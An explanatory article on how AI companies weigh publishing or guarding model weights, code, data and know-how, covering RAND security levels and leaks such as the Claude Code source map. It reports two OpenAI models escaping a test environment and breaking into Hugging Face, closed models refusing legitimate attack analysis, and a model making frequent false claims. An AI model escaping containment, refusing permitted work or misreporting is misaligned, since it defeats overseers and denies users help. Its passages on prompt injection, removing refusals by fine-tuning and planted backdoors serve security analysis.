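# Closed Source Code and Open Model Weights: How AI Companies Decide What to Keep Secret and What to Publish

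## What an AI company can keep secret or publish

An AI company builds its products from a trained model, the programs that train and run it, the data it learned from, the app that customers open, and know-how. The company can publish any of these or keep any of them secret. Most of the public argument is about the model. Developers call a model closed when outsiders can use it only through the developer's own service, and open-weight when anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Some companies offer both kinds. OpenAI, for example, sells access to its main models and in 2025 made two others free to download.

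An AI company's choices about what to publish can look odd. On 15 October 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, released a model named Muse Spark Open for anyone to download. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, estimates that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Yet Meta does not publish Instagram's code, as its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has remarked.

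Anyone can download Meta's expensive model for free, but outsiders cannot see Instagram's code. If Meta keeps that code secret for security, the same reasoning should apply to the model unless the two differ in a way that matters to security. They do, and a list of the assets shows how.

### The assets

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Running a language model means doing a very long series of multiplications and additions on the user's text, using the weights as fixed numbers. Engineers use "parameters" to mean nearly the same thing as weights. The architecture determines the order of the calculations and which results feed into which.

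Source code is program text that people can read and edit, and an AI company has three kinds. Training code prepares the data and adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Inference code loads the finished weights and runs the model to answer a request. Product code is everything else, including the app, the accounts, the payments, the filters that block harmful requests, and the "harness" that gives a model its tools and tasks. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which is a harness built around the Claude models.

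Training data is the text, images, sound and video that the model learned from. Algorithmic insights are techniques that make models better or cheaper to build. Some are recorded in code or internal documents, and others are known to staff but not written down. A system prompt is a set of instructions in ordinary language that the company places before each user's message to steer the model.

| Asset | What a stranger could do with it alone | What the stranger would still lack |
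|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, study and retrain the model, given enough hardware and a compatible inference program | The means to rebuild the model from scratch |
| Training code | Learn how the developer trains; train a new model | Data, and a great many chips |
| Inference code | Run any compatible weights; copy tricks that make models faster | A model |
| Product code | Look for security flaws; build an imitation of the app | The app's users, their data and the servers |
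| Training data | Train a different model; search for private or copyrighted material | The training recipe, and the chips |
| Algorithmic insights | Build better or cheaper models | Staff, data and chips |
| System prompt | See how the developer steers the model; reuse the text; look for ways around it | The model it was written for |

Weights can't be used entirely alone, since a file of 816 billion numbers does nothing until a program reads it, but free inference programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp already run Meta's model. Suitable hardware is also available. At one byte per number, the file takes up about 816 gigabytes, which fits in the combined memory of two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes each.

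Meta also released some code with the weights. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by the Meta team behind the PyTorch programming library, lists fast routines for running the model on chips from several manufacturers and support for retraining it in the free tool TorchTitan. Downloaded copies do not include the filters around Meta's own service, so the company gave this version extra safety training. Meta did not offer the training data in its announcement.

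### From closed to open-source

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places AI models on a scale from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end are models that nobody outside the company can use, such as Google's Flamingo. Next are models that people can use only through a particular app, such as the image generator Midjourney, followed by models that other companies' programs can send requests to, such as Anthropic's Claude 4. The next level, which includes OpenAI's GPT-5, also lets customers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on their own examples. The developer keeps the weights in all these cases, and people call all these models closed. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, come next, and their developers publish the weights. At the last two levels, developers also publish the training data and training code, first with restrictions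 on use and then with none.

"Open-source" has a stricter meaning than the press usually gives it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has also written one for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Muse Spark Open would presumably fail too, because its licence's commercial terms let "many developers" use it for free, which implies that some cannot.

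In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma object to putting all this on a single scale from open to closed. They argue that one scale was enough for ordinary software because access to the source code determined who could inspect, change and redistribute a program. An AI system has data, model files, code, documentation and infrastructure, and each can be open or closed to a different degree. This seems right, and it suits a company that has to decide about each asset separately. The single scale still has one advantage, which is that it marks the step at which the developer releases the weights.

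### Why weights resemble a finished program

Publishing a model's weights is much more like giving away a finished program than showing how it was written. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run but a person can barely read. Vendors of proprietary software ship the binary and keep the source secret. Similarly, training uses data and training code to produce weights. A computer can run the weights, but nobody can tell from reading them why the model behaves as it does.

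In *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, a contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum imagined losing every compiled copy of PostgreSQL, a free database program, and every copy of Llama's weights. The contributor could rebuild PostgreSQL immediately from its source code, but nobody could restore Llama's weights without Meta's data and code.

Model weights differ from a compiled binary in two ways. Compiling a database program from its source code costs little, while retraining a leading model costs so much that few people could do it even with all the code and data. More importantly, weights are much easier to change than a binary. Someone who wants a model to write better legal drafts can fine-tune it on examples of good ones without seeing the original training data. The same method can remove a model's refusals. Published weights are therefore more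 useful to outsiders than a free binary, and easier to abuse.

Another forum contributor, in *Training data access*, rejects the comparison altogether because a model's mathematical operations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the training data. That is true, but a binary's instructions are exactly defined too. In both cases, someone could know every operation and still not know what the computation is for.

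### Whether training data is the real source

If weights are like a binary, something else should be the source code, and many programmers think it is the training data. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) called the Initiative's definition "terrible" because it allows developers to withhold training data. He argued that the data is a neural network's source code because it is how the model gets programmed. He proposed the name "open weights" for models that fall short of open source.

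The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* takes the opposite view, that open-source AI should not require the release of all training data. Anyone can reliably rebuild the Linux kernel from its source, which people wrote line by line, but a language model picks up its behaviour in training, in ways that even its makers struggle to reproduce. The Initiative considered what a practitioner would want in order to modify the system, and its volunteer groups judged the code for training and data processing more important for that purpose than the data. It also argues that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, since hospitals, for example, cannot legally hand out patient records.

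Free-software groups have had trouble deciding what must be released for a machine-learning system to count as free. The Free Software Foundation, as quoted by FOSS Force, will not call a machine-learning application free unless all its training data is also free. Yet in its slides for FOSDEM, a conference of free-software developers, the Foundation acknowledges that the non-software parts of such a system have no equivalent of source code. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) proposed keeping models out of the main archive of Debian, a free operating system, if they came without their original training data or program. The proposer withdrew the proposal in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), writing that the community was "underprepared" to vote.

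Even the terms of the dispute are easy to get wrong. Young (2026) writes in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* that the Initiative's definition includes the training data, but the definition requires only information about the data. The Initiative's published answers add to the confusion because they go further than the definition and list "all legally shareable data" among the things needed to make modifications.

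Which parts of a model someone needs depends largely on what they want to do with it. Fine-tuning a model requires the weights and a modest set of new examples. Rebuilding it, or finding out where it picked up a bias, requires the data and the training code, and the Open Source Initiative considers their absence a serious limitation of open-weight releases. Fine-tuning matters more for security. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) singles out the weights because access to them lets an outsider repurpose a model. Withholding the data while publishing the weights may protect a developer's competitive position or people's privacy, but it does little to limit what outsiders can do with the model.

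### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers divide their work into three aims. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something. Integrity means that nobody can alter it without permission and that its users can trust it is authentic. Availability means that the people who depend on it can use it when they need it. In everyday speech, people usually mean confidentiality when they talk about "security". A company that publishes something gives up its confidentiality entirely, but may improve its integrity and availability.

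The gain is clearest for availability. Brookings points out that a model on a user's own computer keeps working when the cloud or the network fails. It can also be used for work that a provider's rules would block. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's closed models to help investigate, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. The staff then switched to a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and got useful answers.

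The effect of openness on integrity is more mixed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, lists outside scrutiny among the benefits of openness. Researchers can check a model for bugs and biases, and compare its behaviour with its developer's claims, though they have to do this by testing because nobody can check 816 billion numbers by reading them. A user with a private copy also knows that the model will not change unexpectedly. But anyone can alter the weights and pass the result on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) warns that open models often pass through many hands, which gives a single bad actor more chances to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off. Open models are also harder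 to fix, because users have to install each fix themselves and some never will, whereas the host of a closed model can fix it for everybody at once.

The balance also depends on the asset. If Meta published Instagram's code, outsiders could inspect it for flaws, but they could not use it to keep Instagram running during an outage, because users would still need Meta's servers and the photographs stored on them. By contrast, people who copy a model's weights and have suitable hardware can do most of what the model allows without the developer's servers.

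### Release goes one way

A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. Casper and colleagues illustrate it with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. That August OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. If the same fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have posted a better version but could not have withdrawn the old one from the people who had it. Hugging Face now counts more than three million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month.

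*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* therefore places its critical boundary at the moment the weights become public. Anything a developer does after that is less effective. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but determined ones will find a copy elsewhere. Licences also offer limited protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence forbade.

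Secrecy is still not always the right choice, because while a developer waits, researchers and businesses that could use the model have to go without it. But the developer has to look for dangers before release, since it cannot count on correcting them later. One way to do this is a staged release, in which the developer gives access to progressively larger groups and watches for problems while it can still stop.

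The same rule applies to every asset on the list, but the consequences vary widely. A company that regrets publishing a system prompt can write a new one the same afternoon. If it regrets publishing its product code, it can fix the flaws that outsiders find and update its own servers, and the published code will gradually stop matching the live service. But an old set of weights keeps all the capabilities it had when it was released.

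## Working out what each asset gives away and what guarding it costs

A company cannot recall its weights once they are stolen or published. Before it decides to keep an asset secret, it needs some idea of what a thief would gain and what stopping the thief would cost. RAND (2024), a non-profit American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* and listed 44 ways to steal the know-how behind models.

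Security engineers call each of these ways an attack vector. Any large company faces many of them, such as phishing emails, out-of-date software and bribery, but both lists also include armed break-ins. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who also wrote for RAND, adopted 38 vectors from the earlier work and added six. Five of the six depend on people who talk or screens that others can see: former employees, probing questions in friendly conversation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later reveals secrets.

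Neither list deals with product code such as Instagram's. RAND excluded source code from its 2024 work, and the later list covers code only if it contains a technique for improving AI systems.

### What a thief could do with weights and with insights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets a working model. RAND points out that the weights combine the results of everything expensive in AI development, including the chips, the data and the researchers' techniques. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief pays none of that and needs only some hardware and the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words. A stolen model, like a downloaded one, runs without the developer's own filters.

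A thief who learns a training technique can use it to improve models they train later, but does not get a working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Someone who had stolen this method before its inventors published it could have made every language model they trained afterwards more useful. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind on technique needs eight times as much computing to keep up.

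A stolen training recipe only helps someone who can train models. The same report describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese company, matched leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing and budget, partly thanks to new techniques. DeepSeek said its final training run cost $5.6 million, but that figure left out all the earlier research, and analysts have estimated the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A group with $5.6 million and no data centre could not have done the same, even with the recipe.

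Techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as fine-tuning methods, good prompts and programs that let a model use tools, require far fewer chips and much less talent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams, or even individuals, could use such techniques to strengthen models that anyone can download. If so, each open-weight release makes some stolen insights more valuable, because a thief can use them without training a model. A thief with no use for a technique can also sell it to someone who has the chips.

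Weights also overlap with insights, because someone who has a model's weights can work out part of how its developer built it. A company that wants to protect its insights therefore has to protect its weights too. A company that publishes its weights gives away some of its methods, but it probably keeps most of what it knows about cleaning data and running a large training job, since little of that is visible in the weights.

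### What makes an insight hard to guard

Insights vary enormously in size. A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody could memorise. But one of the best-known insights of recent years, the "Chinchilla" result of 2022, can be roughly summarised in about 65 characters: for a fixed computing budget, train a smaller model on more text. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that even the attention mechanism behind modern language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Their report finds no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

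A secret's size matters less if very few people know it, but many techniques are useless unless a lot of people know them. For instance, the engineers who run models have to know a method for running them faster, and each engineer is another person an attacker could trick or hire.

An insight may also exist in several places. A training recipe can be in the code, in an internal document and in the heads of the people who developed it, so someone could get it by hacking, by stealing the document or by listening to those people talk. A company that locked down its code but left the document on a shared drive would gain very little, so the report does not prescribe separate protections for code and ideas.

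Finally, outsiders can sometimes infer an insight from the product. Once companies began selling models that reason at length before they answer, the basic idea was no longer secret, even if the details were. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign in the product, so it makes much more sense to spend money guarding the trick than an idea every customer can see.

These properties determine how hard an insight is to protect, but a company also has to consider how much a thief would want it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest looking at transferability, meaning how well the technique works on other models, hardware and tasks, and at shelf life. An insight loses its value when something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it independently, which may take weeks or years. A company can't easily tell how long its advantage will last, because it doesn't know what its rivals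 have already found.

RAND does not apply this list to product code, but doing so is useful. The code of a large app is far too long to memorize, but many engineers need access to it and it sits on many machines. Much of it is specific to one company's service, so it is less useful elsewhere, and it soon goes out of date because the service keeps changing. It would mainly attract thieves looking for security flaws, rather than those who want to build AI models.

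### The five security levels

Both reports use the same five-level scale. The defences at each level would probably stop an attacker of matching strength, though RAND says only that those at level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to work. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and the measures for protecting insights are added to those for protecting weights at the same level.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main requirements for weights | Examples of what insights add |
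|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Two-step logins, access records and basic staff training; the security team may be one person | Monitoring software on key devices |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, in guarded data centres; security staff on call day and night; tests by outsiders | Sharing only with teams that need to know; exit procedures for departing staff |
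| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a rogue employee | Strict limits on who can reach the weights; background checks; a security team of two dozen or more | Formal compartments; no personal devices or USB drives; covered windows |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Physically separate machines; hardware limits on outgoing data; a security team of about 100 or more | Soundproof and radio-shielded rooms; approval for foreign travel; searches on leaving |
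| 5 | A thousand specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a state's help | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; protection for key staff | Government-style clearance; no remote work; possibly living on site |

The first two levels are mostly ordinary security done properly. But level 2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

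At Level 3, the company starts to restrict its own people. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits its output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them. Staff with access go through extensive screening every six months. Anyone coming from a public area has to pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints to reach the machines, and guards sweep the premises for intruders as often as every hour. The security team should make up at least 5 percent of the company if that comes to more than two dozen people.

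At level 4, security takes priority over other business goals. The security team can veto decisions about products and offices, and the company vets its investors in case one of them uses a stake to demand access. Even two people together can't enter the protected site without further approval. Much of the software that AI researchers normally use would probably fail the required review, so the company would have to put great effort into securing it or write its own.

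In 2024 RAND considered level 5 security "currently not possible" for weights. It thought companies would need new kinds of hardware and probably help from national security agencies. Some level 5 measures for insights, such as clearing staff to government standards, would also depend on a government's cooperation.

All these requirements rest on expert judgement, and the experts RAND interviewed agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A claim to have reached level 4 is therefore much more open to dispute than a claim to have reached level 2, which has a fairly clear meaning.

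RAND did not design its levels as a certification standard, so a developer that states its level is giving its own assessment. The safety policies that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted in 2023 tie protective measures to how dangerous a model is. In 2024 RAND found that such policies did not yet contain concrete security plans, and it offered its levels as a blueprint. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought it likely that many developers had already taken the level 1 and 2 measures for protecting insights, or at least should be interested in taking them. They compared level 3 to what security-conscious defence contractors already do. This is an informed impression of the industry, and a customer or a government cannot learn from it what level any particular company has reached.

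### Why a company can lock up weights

Most of a company's staff need to use its model, but few need to read the file of weights. Testers can send the model text and get text back. Even researchers who fine-tune it can often work through a restricted interface that doesn't show them the weights. So a company can keep the file on a few servers and tightly restrict the data that leaves them.

Limiting outbound bandwidth helps protect model weights because the file is large. For example, Meta has published Muse Spark Open and disclosed that it has 816 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, the file takes up 1,632 gigabytes. Sending it at 100 megabits per second, about the speed of ordinary home broadband, would take about 36 hours.

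A thief could shorten the transfer considerably by compressing the file first. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a downloadable version of the model, stores each parameter in roughly 4 bits. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, the file would be 408 gigabytes and take about 9 hours to transfer. RAND advises companies to assume that thieves will do this, because models compressed to 4 bits still perform decently.

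A thief might not need the whole file. Meta says only 42 billion of the model's parameters are active at a time, which is typical of "mixture-of-experts" models that use different parts for different pieces of text. RAND thinks stealing perhaps a quarter of such a model could give a thief dangerous capabilities. It recommends that a company set its limits as if the file were at most a tenth of its real size. In this example that means about 163 gigabytes, which would take less than four hours to send.

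Nine hours, or four, is not long if nobody is watching, but the company can slow the connection down. One option RAND gives for level 3 is a server on which researchers can run any code they like, but which sends back only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that speed, even 163 gigabytes would take more than 46 years. At level 4, hardware would limit the total data leaving the protected site each year to perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights.

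Limits like these have to suit the size of the model. At level 5, RAND would let up to 50 gigabytes a month leave the isolated network if several people approved. At that rate, someone could remove the 408-gigabyte version of Muse Spark Open in just over eight months. RAND expected leading models to keep growing, and the limit makes more sense for much larger files. It also conceded that the approach might stop working if far smaller models became dangerous. The experts it interviewed disagreed about limiting outgoing data. Some considered it extremely useful, while others thought it would do little against thieves and badly disrupt legitimate work.

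Such a bandwidth limit would not stop an insight from leaking. The 65-character version of the Chinchilla result would pass through the 400-kilobyte-an-hour connection in less than a second, and an employee could also memorize it and take it out of the company.

### Why insights need walls between people

A researcher can use a model without seeing its weights, but cannot improve a training technique without knowing what it is. The company therefore has to share such secrets with researchers, and can at best ensure that few people know many of them, which security agencies call compartmentalisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the need for it the most important difference between guarding insights and guarding weights, and their experts strongly agreed that insights require it.

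The report gives a hypothetical example. One team at an AI company has developed a training recipe that saves hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data on another team, wants to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data. In a company with no compartments, she asks a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. She then downloads it to her laptop. An attacker could now steal the recipe by fooling any one of those people.

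At level 2, Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team. The team head sends a summary that answers her question but leaves out the recipe. Only good discipline enforces this, but an attacker who takes over her account no longer gets the recipe. At level 3, the teams have codenames, and a researcher on the recipe team writes Dr. Chen a summary, which the company logs and labels. If somebody starts collecting summaries from many teams, the monitoring system raises an alarm.

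Level 4 adds separate encryption for each compartment, so an attacker who controls every server Dr. Chen's team uses still can't read the other team's files. Two people have to approve her request, and her copy of the summary carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. By level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through an administrative office, and two people carry the answer between isolated buildings on a storage device. An attacker would have to break into each compartment separately or recruit somebody inside each one.

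Level 5 protects the recipe, but it could also slow research. Dr. Chen's first question probably took a few minutes to answer, and at level 5 the same exchange could take days. She also never learns enough about the recipe to notice that her data might improve it in a way nobody had thought to ask about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI research often advances when someone combines ideas from different areas, but at level 5 the people in the most sensitive compartments may not work in any other.

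An internal coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may accidentally reveal one team's secrets to another. The company therefore has to restrict what its assistants can see, as well as what its employees can see, but an assistant with access to only part of the code is less useful.

### Choosing different levels for different assets

Because these costs differ so much, a company need not guard everything equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights while keeping its insights at level 2, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Costs also favor this split, because level 4 for weights puts heavy restrictions on a file and the fairly small group who handle it, while level 4 for insights restricts where researchers work, what they publish, which countries they visit and whom they talk to about their jobs.

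Protecting the weights at level 4 but the insights only at level 2 has a drawback, though. The attackers that level 4 is meant to stop mostly work for states, and states are the most likely to have the chips and engineers to use a stolen technique. If they can't get the weights, they can try for the insights, which at level 2 are not safe even from a disgruntled employee. The combination is easiest to justify when the main fear is that someone will immediately misuse one dangerous model. It is also reasonable if the insights will soon be out of date or if rivals will probably find them anyway. A company that worries mainly about a foreign state catching up over several years has much less reason to choose it.

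The opposite combination, with strong protection for insights and little for weights, does not fit the scale if the company wants to keep its weights secret, because each insight level includes the weight measures of the same level. RAND leaves out models whose weights the company has decided not to keep secret, because there is no value in securing one copy of something that everybody can download. A developer can therefore publish one model and still guard the techniques it will use for the next, though the published weights may reveal some of them.

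The experts disagreed most about whether the higher security levels are worth the lost productivity. In the 2026 study, they differed over whether a particular company's secrets justified the disruption, though neither side generally disputed that strong security was needed or that it would be expensive. Experts from ordinary cybersecurity questioned the value of soundproofing and radio shielding, while those from intelligence agencies mostly thought them essential against states. RAND found a similar disagreement in 2024 over how many people should have access to the weights. Some experts insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

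Both sides may have lacked some information. Only one of the 20 experts in the 2026 study was listed as specialising in AI research, and most of the others worked in security. They were well placed to judge how an intelligence agency steals a secret, but less so to judge how much a research team slows down when its members can't talk freely. Intelligence officers also have reasons to see states as the main threat, though they may still be right.

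A company has to start preparing before this argument is settled, because isolated buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks can take years to set up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise any developer that might need level 3 or higher in the next several years to begin planning now, even if it later decides that the full measures would cost too much.

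## Checking whether a secret would stay secret

Guarding an asset is worth the money only if the asset stays secret long enough to matter. A thief or an employee can steal it, someone can publish it by mistake, customers can work it out from the product, or another team can have the same idea. RAND designed its security levels mainly against thieves and dishonest employees. The levels help less with mistakes, and no security measure can stop another team from making the same discovery independently.

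| How the secret got out | Documented case | What outsiders got | What they didn't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Claude Code, March 2026 | Product code | Weights, customer data |
| Leak by someone with permission | The first Llama models, March 2023 | Weights | Training code |
| Break-in | Anthropic's business systems, October 2026 | Salary details, transcripts, messages | Weights, source code |
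| Insider | Google engineer, indicted in 2024 | Documents on chips and data-centre software | Weights |
| Inference from outputs | Campaigns against Claude, 2026 | Some of the model's abilities | Weights |
| Independent discovery | Public-key cryptography, 1970s | The whole idea | Nothing they needed |

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Customers run Claude Code on their own computers, and many installed it from npm, a public site where developers share software packages. Anthropic normally published "minified" code there, which is hard for people to read because it has short, meaningless names and no comments. Version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a debugging file that links minified code back to the original. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source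 Map File* explains that the map pointed to the complete original code in Anthropic's cloud storage, where anyone could download it.

A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed the file and posted about it on X, where millions of people saw it. Within hours, others had copied all 512,000 lines of code, in roughly 1,900 files, to GitHub. Anthropic withdrew the version from npm but could not recall the copies, just as a developer cannot recall published weights.

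Bun, the software Claude Code runs on, produces source maps unless someone switches them off, and a one-line setting would have kept the map out of the package. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Roy Paz of the security company LayerX, who thought somebody had taken a shortcut around the normal release checks. Anthropic answered that nobody had bypassed them, which would mean the checks let the file through. It called the leak a packaging mistake "caused by human error, not a security breach", and said no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with an early version of Claude Code in February 2025. Days before the new leak, Fortune had also reported that the company had left close to 3,000 internal files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its unreleased model Mythos.

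Competitors got a detailed guide to building a coding agent. The code includes about 40 tools, each with its own permission checks, and a component of about 46,000 lines that manages requests to the model. According to TechSpot, the agent manages memory over long jobs by always keeping a short index in context and fetching detailed notes only when it needs them. Because its notes may be wrong, it checks them against the code before acting. A competitor could use that design with any model.

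Readers also found Anthropic's plans and some of its problems. Switched-off features included an agent that keeps working in the background while the user is away. According to comments in the code, a current version of a model codenamed Capybara made false claims at a rate in the high 20s of percent, worse than earlier versions. Another feature, "Undercover Mode", was meant to stop the model from mentioning internal information when contributing to public software projects.

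Attackers learned where some of the defences are. Coding agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. A commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that an attacker who knows where the program checks for such instructions can more easily evade those checks. Paz was more concerned about details of Anthropic's internal systems, which could help a capable attacker get around safeguards.

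Another commenter pointed out that anyone who really wanted the code already had it, since the minified program and its prompts were on every customer's machine. This is mostly true, though the minified version left out the comments, which contained the embarrassing error rate. The difference between minified and readable code is also shrinking. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on criminals and spies who used Claude, that "security through obscurity" no longer works because AI can make sense of unusual systems so easily. It was discussing systems connected to the internet, but a model that can understand those can presumably also make minified JavaScript readable.

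A company should therefore treat any program it ships to customers as largely public. Code that runs only on the company's own servers isn't exposed in this way. Someone with a copy of the Instagram app can study the app but can't extract Meta's server programs from it, because Meta never sends those programs to users.

Early reports describe a lot of copying but no attack that used the leaked code. Competitors may have borrowed from it, which would be hard to see from outside. The most immediate danger to Claude Code's users that day came from malicious versions of axios, a networking library that Claude Code depends on, and was separate from the leak. npm carried these versions for about three hours, and anyone who installed or updated Claude Code in that window may also have installed a program that gave attackers control of the computer. Anthropic has since steered users towards its own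 installer instead of npm. The leak did not include Claude's weights, so people who copied the harness still had to pay for a model or find one to download.

### The first Llama leak and the record on weights

Model weights can leak without a break-in. In the best-known case, Meta announced Llama, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Hobbyists soon had the smallest model running on laptops. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect, and in June two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how the company had assessed the risks. In July Meta published Llama 2's weights for anyone to download.

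Something similar happened to the French developer Mistral in January 2024, when an employee of one of its customers posted an early model that Mistral had shared with the customer. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders and relied on every one of them to keep the secret. The measures in the last section for slowing down a connection would have been useless, since the developer had already shared the file willingly. This is a serious weakness of staged releases that hand over the weights, but not of those that run through the developer's own service.

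The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Its experts presumably left out Llama because Meta had distributed the weights itself. NovelAI, a small company with an image generator, comes closest to an exception. It reported a break-in to its code repositories in October 2022, and copies of its models were soon circulating online. None of the best-documented incidents of 2026 was a weight theft at a leading developer.

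This record is better evidence about criminals than about states. A criminal who stole a leading model would probably try to sell it, post it or demand a ransom, all of which attract attention. An intelligence agency would use it quietly, and the victim might never notice or might tell only the government. So it seems fairly safe to conclude that criminals haven't been passing around stolen copies of the leading closed models, but much less safe to rule out that a state has one.

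### Break-ins and insiders

In October 2026 a startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. Four former staff of the disbanded US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company months earlier. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic uses for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models. According to Chowdhary, Cathedral did this under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders test the company's systems and report what they find.

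Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said these did not include source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) adds that, by Anthropic's account, Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and given up. If so, the 12 hours cover only the easier route that Cathedral took afterwards.

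Both companies have an interest in how the public sees the story. Cathedral sells security and has contracts with at least three federal agencies, and its investors value it at $1.4 billion. Anthropic needs to reassure its customers. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated what the findings mean for national security and did not disclose all of its testing, while Cathedral says it looked at as little data as possible. Cathedral's report was still a draft when the news came out.

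On either account, the intruders did not get the weights, as one would hope at a company that guards its weights much more closely than its paperwork. This is less reassuring for algorithmic insights, because a good technique can fit into a single message, and Cathedral's agents could read messages about models. Nobody has said publicly that the agents found such a technique.

Insiders can steal secrets they already have access to. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Prosecutors said Ding had copied confidential documents to a personal cloud account over about a year. The documents described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models.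 In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

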